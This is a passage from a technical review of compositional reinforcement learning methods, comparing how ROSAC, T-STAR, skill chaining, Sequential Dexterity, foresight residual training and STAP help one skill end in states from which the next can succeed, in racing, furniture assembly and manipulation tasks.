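Unlike DAGGER and NAIVE, MADDPG and PAIRED train against an opponent, so their failure needs a different explanation. MADDPG is a general method from 2017 for training several agents at once. In these tests it used one network for the opponent and one for the agent, which received the current subtask as an extra input. Both networks learn together, so each faces a player whose behaviour keeps changing, which makes training unstable. Jothimurugan and colleagues consider this the main problem. MADDPG also does not use the fact that the players take turns.

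Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED in 2020. It has three learners: a protagonist and an antagonist that attempt the same tasks, and an adversary that designs tasks on which the antagonist scores much higher than the protagonist. The difference between their scores is called regret. The adversary gains nothing by setting impossible tasks, because the antagonist fails at those too.

In Jothimurugan and colleagues' version of PAIRED, the adversary learned a set of probabilities for choosing each subtask at each point in the sequence, but it could not react to the agent's exit state. They suggest that PAIRED failed because it doesn't train skills compositionally and relies on algorithms that learn less from each step. Their version used proximal policy optimisation, which discards experience soon after using it, whereas soft actor-critic stores and reuses it. The result therefore gives little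 indication of how well regret would work as an objective if ROSAC's critics computed it.

*Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Gur et al., 2021) also describes the environment-generation methods then available, such as PAIRED, as insufficient for compositional tasks, which are made of many parts. The paper's method, Compositional Design of Environments, trains a generator to build tasks that match the agent's current ability and to favour those on which the agent is weak.

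### Does the opponent have to choose the worst subtask?

Jothimurugan and colleagues also tested a version of ROSAC that chose the next subtask at random during training. In the rooms, this version learned good skills but needed more steps than the full algorithm, so choosing hard sequences makes learning faster, at least in this environment. They did not report the same test for the car.

The random version changed only step 2 and still valued every exit in step 3 by its worst next subtask. No test replaced that minimum with an average over the next subtasks, so it is unclear how much of ROSAC's advantage comes from assuming the worst. The comparison with DAGGER shows that an exit value helps, but an average might have worked nearly as well, particularly because difficult pairs are so common in random sequences.

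### The hand-crafted reward was not in the race

Jothimurugan and colleagues present their method as an alternative to hand-crafted rewards, but they did not test it against a method that uses them. The closest baseline is NAIVE, which they describe as similar to Ivanov and colleagues' 2021 approach. However, NAIVE trains skills only to complete each subtask, without the 2021 penalty for straying from the middle of the lane after a turn. Its failure therefore shows that skills need some guidance about the states they end in, but not that learning the value of those states works better than hand-written guidance.

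The instructions for the released code, *Framework for Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, list commands for ROSAC, its random version, AROSAC and the four baselines, but none for the 2021 reward. There appears to be no later head-to-head test either.

Comparing the published results directly would not settle the matter, because the two studies differ in too many ways:

| | 2021 study | 2023 study |
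|---|---|---|
| Car's controls | Steering only | Steering and throttle |
| Laser readings | 21 | 1,081 |
| Detecting the end of a segment | Trained networks | Assumed to work |
| Skills | Two, mirrored for left turns | Five |
| Evidence | Proof for tracks of any length | Simulated tracks of up to 25 segments |

The 2023 car may have had an easier problem because it could brake, but it also had to learn left turns separately, since they weren't mirrored from its right turns.

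The 2023 reward also guides the car, since its distance term pulls the car towards the centre of the exit. This is a mild form of the 2021 preference for the middle of the lane. The formula doesn't specify whether the distance includes only position or also speed and heading, which are part of the car's state. If it includes heading, the reward also favours a particular direction at the exit. Either way, the pull is weak, because a car that crosses the exit half a metre off centre loses only 0.25 on its last step, and the completion bonus has to be much larger than that.

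The bonus has to be large because every new segment begins with penalties. Suppose a car approaches an exit 4 metres away in 20 equal steps. Its squared distances from the centre add up to about 99. With a bonus of only 50, the car would do better to stop just short of the previous exit, where the penalty is close to zero, than to enter this segment. The designer therefore has to set $B$ with the length of the segments in mind, but this is much easier than tuning the 2021 weights because any sufficiently large value gives the right preference.

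### The price of preparing for the worst

Worst-case training gives up reward in common situations to protect against bad ones. This can lower average reward if the bad situations are rare. Suppose exit A is worth 10 before most subtasks but only 2 before one hard subtask, and exit B is always worth 7. An agent trained for the worst case picks B, so it gets 3 less before most subtasks and 5 more before the hard one.

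| How often the hard subtask follows | Average value of A | Average of A's worst 5% of hand-offs | Worst-case value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.92 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 5% | 9.6 | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Training for the worst case always leads to B. If the hard subtask follows only 1% of the time, B gives the agent 2.92 less per hand-off than it could have had, a loss of 29%. Training for the average leads to A in the first two rows, which is risky if a value of 2 means a crash.

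The third column offers a compromise. Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization*, used it to train skills in a simulator whose physical settings were uncertain. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst fraction $q$ of cases. They minimised the average loss while keeping this tail below a limit $\zeta$:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}[C] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[C \mid C \geq \mathrm{VaR}_q(C)\right] \leq \zeta$$

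Here $C$ is the total loss in a run, $\theta$ is the skills' parameters, and $\mathrm{VaR}_q$ is the loss that the worst fraction $q$ of runs reach or exceed. In the example, a rule could require the worst 5% of hand-offs to be worth at least 5 on average. This rule would allow exit A if the hard subtask followed 1% of the time, but not if it followed 5% of the time.

Hiraoka and colleagues tested their method on three simulated walking and hopping robots. The resulting skills did better in the worst case than skills trained for the average, and better on average than skills trained for the worst case. They were responding to earlier work, such as *Learning Robust Options* (2018), that trained skills for the worst physical settings. In that paper, skills trained this way with neural networks handled a much wider range of physical conditions than ordinarily trained skills. But the training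 did not account for how likely each setting was, so it could produce overly cautious skills even when the worst setting was extremely unlikely.

Both studies varied the physics rather than the order of subtasks, so they show only that the trade-off exists in a related problem. Applying the compromise to hand-offs would also require estimating how often each subtask comes next, which worst-case training doesn't need.

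Jothimurugan and colleagues offer a simpler remedy for unrealistic sequences by restricting the opponent to a list of permitted subtasks at each hand-off, so that the agent practises only on realistic tracks. They describe this as a change to step 2, where the algorithm picks the next subtask. The minimum in step 3 needs the same restriction, because otherwise the agent's exits would still be scored against subtasks that can never follow.

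Some restrictions are harder to express. For example, a flat track can't make many right turns in a row through short segments without running into itself, so whether another right turn is possible depends on several earlier segments. The value $V(s, \sigma)$ depends only on the present state and subtask, so the state would have to include the recent history. A restriction also can't represent a sequence that is possible but rare, because it can only allow or forbid the sequence.

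A subtask that can't be completed from any exit causes a different problem. Suppose one of three next subtasks is worth 0 from every exit, while the other two are each worth 9 from exit A and 3 from exit B. The worst-case value is 0 at both exits, so the agent has no reason to prefer A. The same can happen temporarily early in training, when one skill is far behind the rest. PAIRED avoids this problem in principle by using regret, because its adversary gains nothing from a task that the antagonist can't complete.

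Worst-case training makes the most sense when the agent can't control the order of subtasks, as with a car on an unknown track. In Neary and colleagues' labyrinths, the system's planner chose the route, so it could avoid rooms where the agent was unreliable. Each skill in such a system only needs to leave the agent able to do the subtasks that the planner might pick next.

### New sequences without an opponent

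*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much worse a policy can do on new sequences than on those it trained on. The limit grows as the new sequences differ more from the training sequences in how often each subtask occurs, which other subtasks accompany it, and which states and actions occur in a given sequence. The accompanying subtasks can differ greatly even if the policy has practised every subtask, so low error in training doesn't guarantee good results on new combinations.

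The skills in ROSAC receive no information about the rest of the sequence, so a new combination of subtasks can harm them only by starting them in bad states. During training, the opponent searches for combinations that produce such states. A policy that receives the whole instruction at once can also fail because the instruction is unfamiliar.

Tests on a physical robot support this division into subtasks. In *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a system that ran one subtask at a time made more progress on 13 tasks of two to five steps than a model fine-tuned on complete instructions. The fine-tuned model improved mainly on combinations it had been trained on. Training subtasks from a wider range of starting states, which AROSAC's pool also provides, helped with new combinations.

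An agent can also plan for the coming subtasks instead of preparing for every possible successor. In *Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning*, Xu and Fekri (2025) start from a logical description of the whole task, divide it into subtasks of reaching one condition while avoiding another, and use implicit planning to account for the dependencies between them. The agent can then avoid ending a subtask in a state that is a compromise between possible successors, but only if it knows the task in advance.

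### What people still supply

ROSAC removes the need to score exit states by hand, but people still choose the subtasks and their boundaries. Jothimurugan and colleagues name the fixed list of subtasks as a limitation and suggest combining their method with algorithms that discover skills. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) partly automates task design for AI agents that carry out long tasks. Its agent explores an environment and generates multi-part tasks and rewards for each part, without training tasks annotated by people. On three benchmarks, it outperformed the other self-play methods tested, with the largest gains on tasks that needed several dependent operations.

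People also have to write a basic reward for each subtask, choose the size of the completion bonus, define how coordinates change at a hand-off and provide a way to detect when a subtask is complete. The car experiments assumed this detection was available. Three of the four researchers later addressed the remaining work on rewards in a 2025 tutorial, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues), which describes reward design as potentially tedious and error-prone and recommends logical specifications of the desired behaviour instead.

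ROSAC and AROSAC generalised to new orders of known subtasks, in simulation. The opponent can change the order of subtasks but not the physics, so the skills are robust only to changes in order. The tests included no new subtasks, new surfaces, faulty sensors or real cars. Adding a 60-degree bend would require defining its exit region and training a sixth skill. The five existing skills would probably need more training too, because the worst-case next subtask at each of their exits could now be the new bend.

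## Training each skill to end where the next one can start

A car on an unknown track has to leave every bend ready for any turn. A robot that assembles a table from a fixed plan has an easier problem, because each skill always has the same successor. Engineers can retrain the later skill to succeed from more starting states, or the earlier skill to end in states that suit the later one. Several methods do both. These methods differ mainly in how they judge the state in which a skill ends. Some check how closely it resembles states from which the next skill has succeeded, while others estimate the chance of completing later subtasks from it.

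### Widening the later skill

Clegg, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to dress*, trained an animated character to put on a T-shirt and a jacket. Packt Hub's *This AI generated animation can dress like humans using deep reinforcement learning* lists four subtasks for the jacket: pull a sleeve over the first arm, move the second arm behind the back, put that hand into the other sleeve, and return to a resting position. Each subtask has its own skill, and a simple controller switches between the skills in a set order. Cloth folds and sticks in response to small movements, so a skill can leave the jacket in many positions.

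Clegg and colleagues dealt with this using a policy sequencing algorithm that matches each skill's starting states to the previous skill's end states. Lee and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for furniture assembly, trained each skill separately and then retrained it from the previous skill's end states. In their version, 80% of the retraining runs use starting states sampled from a bell-shaped distribution fitted to those end states. The other 20% use the skill's original starting states, so that it still works from them.

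Policy sequencing makes unfamiliar exit states familiar. It doesn't teach the earlier skill to avoid blocking states, and Lee and colleagues point out a further problem. A skill that starts from a wider range of states often ends in a wider range too, so the next skill has to cover even more. A simple model shows when this happens. Suppose that one number measures how far a state is from ideal, and that each skill multiplies the deviation it inherits by $k$ and adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The variance after skill $i$ is then

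$$v_i = k^2 v_{i-1} + 1$$

If the initial deviation is zero, the standard deviation never exceeds 1.15 with $k = 0.5$, however long the chain. With $k = 1$, it reaches 2 after four skills and keeps growing. With $k = 1.5$, it reaches 4.4 after four skills.

Ivanov and colleagues' racing car has a low $k$ because its reward makes it return to the middle of the lane after every turn. In furniture assembly, by contrast, the robot may knock one table leg across the workspace while attaching another, and nothing in the current subtask rewards it for putting that leg back. The deviation remains until a later skill has to deal with it.

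### T-STAR

Lee and colleagues' method, T-STAR (from "terminal state regularization"), widens each skill's initiation set and also draws the previous skill's exit states towards it. For each skill $i$ it trains a discriminator, a network $D_i$ that learns to separate the states from which the skill has succeeded from the states in which the previous skill has ended. The network minimises

$$L_i = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim I_i}\left[(D_i(s) - 1)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim T_{i-1}}\left[D_i(s)^2\right]$$

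The first term pushes the score towards 1 for successful start states, and the second pushes it towards 0 for the previous skill's exit states. Many states belong to both groups and get a score in between. If a state has frequency $p$ among the successful starts and $q$ among the exits, the score that minimises the loss is $p/(p+q)$.

The previous skill then earns a bonus for ending in states with a high score. Its full reward is

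$$R_i = \lambda_1 R_{\text{env}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda_3\, \mathbb{1}(s' \in T_i)\, D_{i+1}(s')$$

$R_{\text{env}}$ is a hand-written reward for the subtask. $R_{\text{imitation}}$ gives up to 1 per step for behaviour that a second discriminator can't distinguish from an expert's. The last term applies only when the subtask is complete, so it is a terminal reward that uses the first discriminator's score in place of the continuation value. Lee and colleagues set its weight $\lambda_3$ to 10,000.

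Each skill first trains alone for 20 to 25 million steps. T-STAR then cycles through the subtasks in order:

1. The robot starts subtask $i$, usually from a stored exit state of skill $i-1$ and otherwise from one of the original start states.
2. If the run succeeds, the algorithm adds its first state to the examples of $I_i$ and its last state to the examples of $T_i$.
3. It updates both discriminators for this subtask.
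4. It updates skill $i$ with the three-part reward and moves on to the next subtask.

The two kinds of retraining help each other. As a skill learns to succeed from more states, its discriminator gives those states higher scores, and as the previous skill learns to end closer to the initiation set, the later skill has fewer new starting states to learn.

Lee and colleagues tested T-STAR on two simulated pieces of IKEA furniture, a table with four legs and a chair, each of which needed four subtasks. Both methods in the table below trained for about 200 million steps in total, including the separate training. The results come from 200 test runs for each of five training runs.

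| | Policy sequencing | T-STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Table: average progress | 63% | 90% |
| Table: fully assembled | 59% | 87% |
| Chair: average progress | 77% | 89% |
| Chair: fully assembled | 0% | 56% |

The best single policy, trained for the same number of steps, averaged 21% progress on the table and 22% on the chair, which is less than one part.

The paper reports that policy sequencing averaged 77% progress but never completed a chair. These figures are inconsistent, because each part counts for a quarter and a robot that never completes the chair can average at most 75%. Still, it is clear that the robot usually attached the first three parts and then failed at the fourth. Lee and colleagues attribute this failure to the wide range of states in which the third skill ended. They plotted 300 of these states at several points in training. Between 36 and 45 million steps, the states spread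 out under policy sequencing and drew closer together under T-STAR. This is direct evidence that exit states can spread, but it covers only one skill of one task. Because adversarial training was unstable, Lee and colleagues reported the best version of each policy found during training, so an engineer who used the final version might do worse.

T-STAR relied on a great deal of human work, although Lee and colleagues describe it as the first method of its kind to solve these tasks "without manual engineering". In the appendix, they call the environment's reward "heavily shaped", with separate phases for reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and aligning, and the robot received the current phase as an input. A hand-programmed controller provided 200 demonstrations for each part, each 200 to 900 steps long. People chose the subtask boundaries, and the simulator signalled when each subtask was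 complete.

After every subtask, the arm also returned to its usual position in the centre of the workspace. Lee and colleagues say that T-STAR could in theory work without this reset, but they did not test that. The reset removed most differences in the arm's position, so the hand-offs varied mainly in where the furniture parts lay. This reset may account for much of the success of both methods. In Zhang, Xiang and Chen's tests, resetting the arm was enough to fix most failed hand-offs.

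### Initiation sets that shrink by mistake

T-STAR's targets come from a growing collection of successful starts. Other methods train a classifier to mark the boundary of the initiation set, and the set can shrink when it shouldn't. In *Robustly Learning Composable Options in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Bagaria, Senthil and colleagues found this problem in skill chaining, which Konidaris and Barto introduced in 2009.

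Skill chaining divides a task into skills automatically. The agent first learns a skill that reaches the final goal from nearby, and a classifier learns which states the skill works from. These states, called the skill's initiation set, become the goal of a second skill. The second skill's initiation set becomes the goal of a third, and so on until an initiation set contains the agent's starting state. The chaining condition holds by design because each skill is trained to reach the initiation set of the skill that runs after it.

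When a skill starts inside the region and fails, the classifier moves the boundary inwards, but a success hardly moves it because the classifier already included that state. The agent never starts the skill outside the region, so it finds no evidence that would move the boundary outwards. A few failures by a half-trained skill can therefore exclude states from which the finished skill would succeed. They also shrink the target of the previous skill, and the disturbance passes back to earlier skills in the chain.

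Bagaria and colleagues use two classifiers for each skill. An optimistic one determines where the agent may try the skill, and it includes states where success is uncertain so that the agent can discover that the skill works there. A pessimistic one includes only states from which success is very likely, and the previous skill is trained to end in those states. With enough training, both classifiers' boundaries should converge on the true boundary of the states from which the skill succeeds.

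They made two further changes. Each skill learned to reach any chosen point in its target region, so it could adjust when the region moved. The agent also learned a model of how its actions changed its state and used that model to plan. In tests with a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze, each of the three changes raised the estimated probability of completing the whole chain. Across the tests, the final system learned at least five times as efficiently as the skill-chaining algorithm it was built on.

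The target region doesn't rank the states inside it. Bagaria and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which state to aim for. When the robot aimed for one from which the next skill had already succeeded, it often overshot the goal and had to turn back. It took more direct routes when it chose states by calculating values backwards from the goal, which also takes into account how much work remains.

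People supplied a reward for reaching the goal, but no demonstrations, shaped rewards or subtask boundaries. However, the skills work only for that goal. Each region depends on the one after it, so a different goal would probably need a new chain.

### Looking past the next subtask

T-STAR's discriminator also misses some differences between exit states. Suppose a skill ends half the time in state X and half the time in state Y, and the next skill succeeds 90% of the time from X and 50% of the time from Y. If all starts come from these exits, 64% of the successful ones are at X and 36% at Y. The ideal discriminator then scores X at 0.56 and Y at 0.42, a much smaller gap than the one between the success rates. Both states would score 0.5 if the next skill succeeded 50% of the time from each, and also if it succeeded 90% of the time from each. The score depends on how often each state appears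 among the successful starts and among the exits, and it doesn't reflect anything that happens after the next subtask.

In a surgical training exercise from *Value-Informed Skill Chaining for Policy Learning of Long-Horizon Tasks with Surgical Robot* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), one simulated arm picks up a block and hands it to a second arm, which places it on a peg. A small change in the first arm's grip can make the hand-over harder, and the second arm may then take the block at an angle that doesn't fit the peg.

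Huang and colleagues first train a skill for each subtask. Each skill accepts a subgoal, which specifies where the object and the tool should end up. They then freeze the skills and train a chaining policy that picks a subgoal at the start of each subtask. The chaining policy uses the value

$$V(s_i) = \Pr(\text{whole task succeeds} \mid \text{subtask } i \text{ starts in } s_i)$$

The agent receives a reward of 1 when the whole task succeeds and nothing before that. To estimate the value of a subgoal, the algorithm uses the value of starting the next subtask from the state where the skill ended. Repeated updates pass information about the last subtask back to the first.

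The system completed 85.2% of runs in the block task, 81.8% in a similar task that also required turning the object, and 57.1% in a four-part task with a sliding door. T-STAR completed 67.7%, 65.3% and 45.4%. The original version of T-STAR made no progress on these tasks, possibly because the reward was so sparse, so Huang and colleagues had to adapt it to their own framework. The T-STAR figures therefore apply to the idea of matching exits to starts rather than to T-STAR as published.

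A better test kept everything else the same and changed only how the system scored exit states:

| Score for an exit state | Block task | Task with turning |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to good states at this hand-off | 66.2% | 64.1% |
| Resemblance at this and all later hand-offs | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| Success at the subtask | 61.4% | 60.3% |
| Success at the whole task | 85.2% | 81.8% |

Most of the benefit came from considering all later hand-offs, which added 10 percentage points in one task and 13 in the other. Scoring estimated success instead of resemblance added another 9 and 4 points, but results varied by 4 to 8 points between training runs, so the smaller gain could be chance. When the success estimate covered only a subtask, the system did slightly worse than with resemblance.

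Huang and colleagues also tried the block task on a real surgical robot, which succeeded in 16 of 20 trials. The robot followed movements that the policy had generated in simulation, so the trials show that the planned movements were accurate enough, but not that the skills could react to what happened during execution.

### Working backwards from the last skill

*Sequential Dexterity* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) changes the skills instead of their subgoals. A robot hand with 16 joints searches a box of 72 toy blocks for a particular one, turns it, grasps it and inserts it into a structure. How the hand turns the block affects both the grasp and the insertion after it.

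Training first goes forwards, with each skill starting from the exit states of the previous one. It then goes backwards. For each skill $i$, a network $F_i$ learns to predict the total reward that the skill will collect, given the last ten time steps before the hand-off. The previous skill trains again with this prediction as an extra reward:

$$R'_{i-1} = \lambda_1 R_{i-1} + \lambda_2 F_i(s_{T-10}, \ldots, s_T)$$

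The network receives ten steps because a single step may not show how the block is moving. With only one step, success on the block task fell from 46% to 38%.

Retraining runs backward from the second-to-last skill to the first. For example, the grasping skill learns to hold the block in a way that suits insertion, and the turning skill then learns to suit this new grasp. A subtask's requirements can affect skills more than one step earlier only if each prediction includes the extra reward that the retrained skill earns, and it is unclear from the paper's notation whether it does.

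Chen and colleagues used five types of block for training and three only for testing. In the second task, the hand picked up a tool and turned it until it was ready to use. It trained with a hammer and also had to handle a spatula and a spoon.

| Method | Blocks: all types | Tools: all types | Real robot: one block of the first type | Real robot: two stacked blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy sequencing | 16% | 32% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
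| T-STAR | 19% | 37% | 3 of 15 | 0 of 13 |
| Chen and colleagues | 46% | 60% | 12 of 20 | 5 of 15 |

The two methods treated different block positions as good for grasping. T-STAR's discriminator accepted many positions in which the block's studs pointed sideways. The hand could grasp such a block but then had trouble inserting it. Chen and colleagues' network favoured positions with the studs facing up.

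The robot also uses the predictions to choose which skill to run. At each decision, it checks the networks from the last subtask backwards and picks the first skill whose predicted reward is high enough. It can therefore go back to searching if the block gets buried, or skip a subtask that is already done. Allowing up to three switches raised the success rate by more than 30 percentage points. On the real robot, every method could switch up to ten times, so switching alone doesn't explain the difference between their results.

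Chen and colleagues argue that working backwards makes reward design easier. The reward for grasping doesn't need to specify how to hold a block for insertion, because that requirement comes from the next skill. But they still wrote a reward formula for every subtask. The search formula combined the block's visible area, the fingers' distance from it, and penalties for large movements and forces, with four weights to set. They also chose the weights for the extra reward and the thresholds for switching, and scripted a final push because the real hand was too weak to press the blocks together.

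The skills worked on some new objects. On the three types of block kept for testing, the hand succeeded 53%, 22% and 16% of the time, compared with 51 to 63% on the training types. It succeeded 81% of the time with the hammer, 57% with the spatula and 43% with the spoon. The skills also transferred to a real hand, which is better evidence of robustness to new conditions than most hand-off methods have. However, training had varied friction, object weight and sensor noise, and this variation may have helped as much as the better exit states.

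### When better skills make a worse chain

*Foresight Residual RL for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to vision-language-action models. In its simulated task, a robot grasps a wrench, fits it onto a nut with less than 2 millimetres of clearance, and turns the nut by at least 60 degrees. A shallow fit can count as a success at the fitting step, but the wrench can then slip off during the turn.

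They fine-tuned an existing model, π0, separately for each subtask and then froze it. A small second network learned to adjust its movements, with the adjustments scaled down to a tenth. One version of this network received a reward only for completing its subtask. The other used what Liu and colleagues call foresight, and trained as follows:

1. The last skill, turning the nut, trains with a reward for success alone.
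2. The frozen model for the previous subtask runs until it has produced 2,560 successful exit states.
3. The next skill runs five times from each of these states, and the algorithm counts the successes.
4. A network learns to predict the next skill's success rate from two camera images of the exit state.
5. The previous skill trains with its success reward multiplied by this prediction. The procedure then moves back one subtask and repeats from step 2.

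If the network predicts a 30% chance that the next subtask will succeed, completing the current one earns 0.3 instead of 1. The agent therefore gives up a little reliability in the current subtask if this leads to much better exit states.

| | π0 alone | Trained for success only | Trained with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp, tested alone | 87.1% | 98.4% | 95.7% |
| Insert, tested alone | 45.7% | 92.2% | 91.4% |
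| Turn, tested alone | 93.4% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Whole task | 41.4% | 54.5% | 85.6% |

Multiplying the skills' separate success rates gives the rate at which they would complete the whole task if hand-offs did no harm. For the skills trained for success alone, that product is 90%, but they completed the task only 54.5% of the time, about the same as a single π0 model trained on the whole task (54.9%). With foresight, the product is 87%, close to the measured rate of 85.6%.

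Training for success alone also made the exit states worse. The predictor gave the original model's grasps an average score of 0.64. Further training made grasps more reliable but cut the score to 0.32, because the robot learned to hold the wrench at angles that passed the grasp test but made insertion difficult. With foresight, the average was 0.73. The robot also completed both grasping and inserting more often with foresight, 87.3% of the time compared with 55.5% after success-only training. This matters because the predictor also supplied the reward, so its scores would be weak evidence by themselves.

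Liu and colleagues trained a predictor instead of using the next skill's own critic because a critic is accurate mainly for the states its own skill trained from, which may differ from the states where the previous skill ends. Chen and colleagues' results support this choice, since a baseline that used the skills' existing value estimates completed only 8% of block runs. ROSAC's critics are less exposed to this problem because its runs continue from one subtask into the next.

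The predictor covers only the next subtask. That is enough for insertion, because only one subtask follows it. For grasping, Liu and colleagues assume that once the wrench is on the nut, the chance of turning it no longer depends on the grasp. This assumption seems to do little harm here, but Huang and colleagues' results suggest that it could matter in longer chains. Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with T-STAR or either of the 2023 methods that cover later subtasks too.

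They needed no shaped reward, but people had to provide a success test for each subtask and 2,560 demonstrations of it from an expert system that knew the exact position of every object. The method also relies on a simulator that can return to the same exit state five times. On a real robot, someone would have to recreate each grasp by hand, or the method would have to learn from a single attempt per state.

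### Orders outside the training

None of these methods was tested on an order of subtasks that it had not trained on. The evidence for generalisation concerns other changes:

| Method | Main human inputs | Conditions tested |
|---|---|---|
| Clegg and colleagues | Subtasks and their order, rewards, choice of cloth measurements | Several dressing tasks in simulation |
| Lee and colleagues | Shaped reward, 200 demonstrations per part, boundaries, arm reset | Parts moved by up to 2 cm and turned by up to 3 degrees |
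| Bagaria and colleagues | Reward for reaching the goal | Mazes with a single goal each |
| Huang and colleagues | 200 demonstrations per subtask, boundaries, success tests | Simulation, and planned movements on a real robot |
| Chen and colleagues | A reward for each subtask, boundaries, switching thresholds | New blocks and tools, and a real hand |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,560 demonstrations per subtask, boundaries, success tests | Random positions and five sizes of wrench and nut, in simulation |

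*Get Dressed!* (SIGGRAPH Asia 2018) reports that choosing the rewards and cloth measurements carefully was crucial for the dressing tasks, so retraining on exit states did not remove the need for reward design.

Chen and colleagues' robot can run its skills in a different order when something goes wrong, but only to repair or skip steps of the same task. Stacking two blocks repeats the same four subtasks. Neither tests whether, for example, a grasp learned for insertion would suit handing the block to a person.

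These skills are likely to work less well in a new order, because each is trained for a single successor, like the agent in the two-exit example that always faces a left turn next. A hand that always presents the studs facing up does better at insertion because it has specialised in what comes next. The more it specialises, the less training is affected by the other states it could end in.

Extending the methods to several possible successors would require changes to the training as well as more data. T-STAR could train a discriminator for each skill against the end states of all the others, but it would need a rule for combining the scores of a skill's possible successors. Using the lowest score would prepare for the worst case, as ROSAC does, while using the average would favour common sequences. The methods of Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues also need a last skill to work backwards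 from. If any subtask can follow any other, there is no last skill, and training would have to cycle through the skills repeatedly until the estimates settled.

Even adding a step to the end of a fixed sequence affects the earlier skills. If Liu and colleagues' robot also had to return the wrench to its holder, the turning skill would need retraining to end with a suitable grip. That retraining could change which insertions work best, so the predictors and skills for insertion and grasping might need retraining too.

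## Choosing good exit states at run time with fixed skills

A robot that can already finish each subtask in several ways doesn't need retraining. It can choose an ending that suits the next subtask once it knows what that is. For example, a robot can hold an L-shaped hook in many places, but only some of these grips let it pull in a distant block. The skill for picking up the hook doesn't have to favour those grips, as long as the robot chooses one of them when the next subtask is pulling. In the two-exit example, the agent that knew its next turn benefited in the same way.

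### Repairing a bad exit state

A robot can also let a skill end in a bad state and then correct that state before the next skill starts. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Complex Skills by Learning Transition Policies*, kept their skills fixed and trained an extra transition policy for each one, which runs just before it. For instance, when a simulated two-legged robot has to switch from walking forwards to walking backwards, the transition policy moves it into a posture from which the backward skill works.

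Rewarding a transition policy only when the next skill succeeds gives it a single, late signal per attempt. To provide more frequent rewards without writing them by hand, Lee and colleagues trained a second network to estimate how close a state is to the next skill's initiation set. They trained it on earlier attempts to give high scores to states shortly before a successful start and low scores to states that led to failure. The transition policy's reward at each step is the increase in this score, so, as with potential-based shaping, the robot gains nothing by moving back and forth.

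*Training Transition Policies via Distribution Matching for Complex Tasks* (2021) trains transition policies to produce states and actions like those of the next skill, instead of using the closeness score. The system also learns when to switch. The paper reports higher success rates than earlier transition methods.

Neither version can rescue an agent from a truly blocking state, since the transition policy also has to act from that state. A racing car about to hit a wall has no time for a transition. In other cases, the only repair is to undo the subtask, as when a robot has to put the hook down and pick it up again. Lee and colleagues also argue in their later T-STAR paper that robots and objects can end up in too many configurations for a single policy to handle.

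*Don't Drop the BATON* (Xu, Shang and Ferrara, 2026) provides some direct evidence that repair alone isn't enough. In its system, a language model directs a frozen vision-language-action model through 26 simulated kitchen tasks. For each hand-off, the system stores two conditions in plain language. One describes what the scene must look like before the next subtask starts, and the system restores the scene if necessary, for example by straightening a wrist left rotated after opening a drawer. The other describes how the current subtask must end, such as with a grip that keeps the drawer's handle within reach for closing it. The system completed 63.5% of full tasks with both conditions, but less than 38% with only one of them, whichever it was.

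The system finds these conditions by practising one subtask or hand-off at a time. If each subtask takes four attempts on average, practising five separately takes about 20 attempts, while getting all five to succeed in a single run takes about 1,000. On a real robot arm, the system completed 47.5% of 40 runs, compared with 27.5% for a system that had the same components but practised whole tasks.

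### Planning with the skills' own success estimates

A robot can avoid many repairs by predicting where each skill will end. *STAP* (Agia, Migimatsu and colleagues, 2022) did this with four skills for a robot arm: picking up an object, placing it, and pulling or pushing it with a hook. Each skill is a programmed movement with four adjustable numbers. For picking up, these are the three coordinates of the grip and the rotation of the gripper.

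Each skill trains alone for 200,000 attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Because each attempt consists of a single choice of the four numbers, the expected reward equals the probability of success. Training yields a policy that suggests numbers and a function $Q(s, a)$ that estimates how likely the numbers $a$ are to work in state $s$. The same attempts train a model that predicts the positions of all the objects after the skill has run.

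At run time, the robot receives a sequence of $H$ skills and looks for the choices $a_1, \ldots, a_H$ that maximise

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{h=1}^{H} Q_h(s_h, a_h)\right]$$

where $s_1$ is the current state and the models predict the later ones. It searches as follows:

1. For each skill in the sequence, the planner draws numbers at random from around the policy's suggestion.
2. The skill's model predicts the resulting state, from which the next skill's numbers are drawn in the same way.
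3. The planner multiplies the estimated success probabilities along the sequence.
4. It repeats this for many candidate plans, keeps the best ones, draws new candidates close to them and repeats the process. It then returns the plan with the highest score.

Suppose one grip on the hook succeeds 95% of the time but leaves only a 20% chance of pulling in the block, while another succeeds 85% of the time and leaves an 80% chance. Multiplying the probabilities gives the first plan a score of 0.19 and the second 0.68, so the robot accepts the slightly riskier grip. Adding them instead could give a high score to a plan that is certain to fail. Nine certain skills and one impossible skill add up to 9, the same as ten skills that each succeed 90% of the time. Their products are 0 and about 0.35.

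Agia and colleagues tested STAP on nine simulated tasks of 4 to 10 skills, with 100 random arrangements of the objects for each. None of the skills had been trained on these sequences. The main baseline, Deep Affordance Foresight, also plans with learned models but trains them on whole tasks, and Agia and colleagues trained a separate version on each of the nine. STAP did about as well as these versions on four tasks and better on two, both of which required the robot to clear obstacles before pushing a block under a rack. On other tasks of the same kind, the baseline's models matched STAP on only two and did much worse on most of the rest.

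In a smaller test on two of the simplest tasks, STAP came close to the success rate of a planner that tried every candidate in the full simulator, and took about a ten-thousandth of the time. However, running the skills one after another without planning also worked well on these tasks, so the comparison is better evidence of STAP's speed than of the value of choosing exits. Agia and colleagues also ran the skills on a real robot but reported no success rates for it.

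### Sampling several endings

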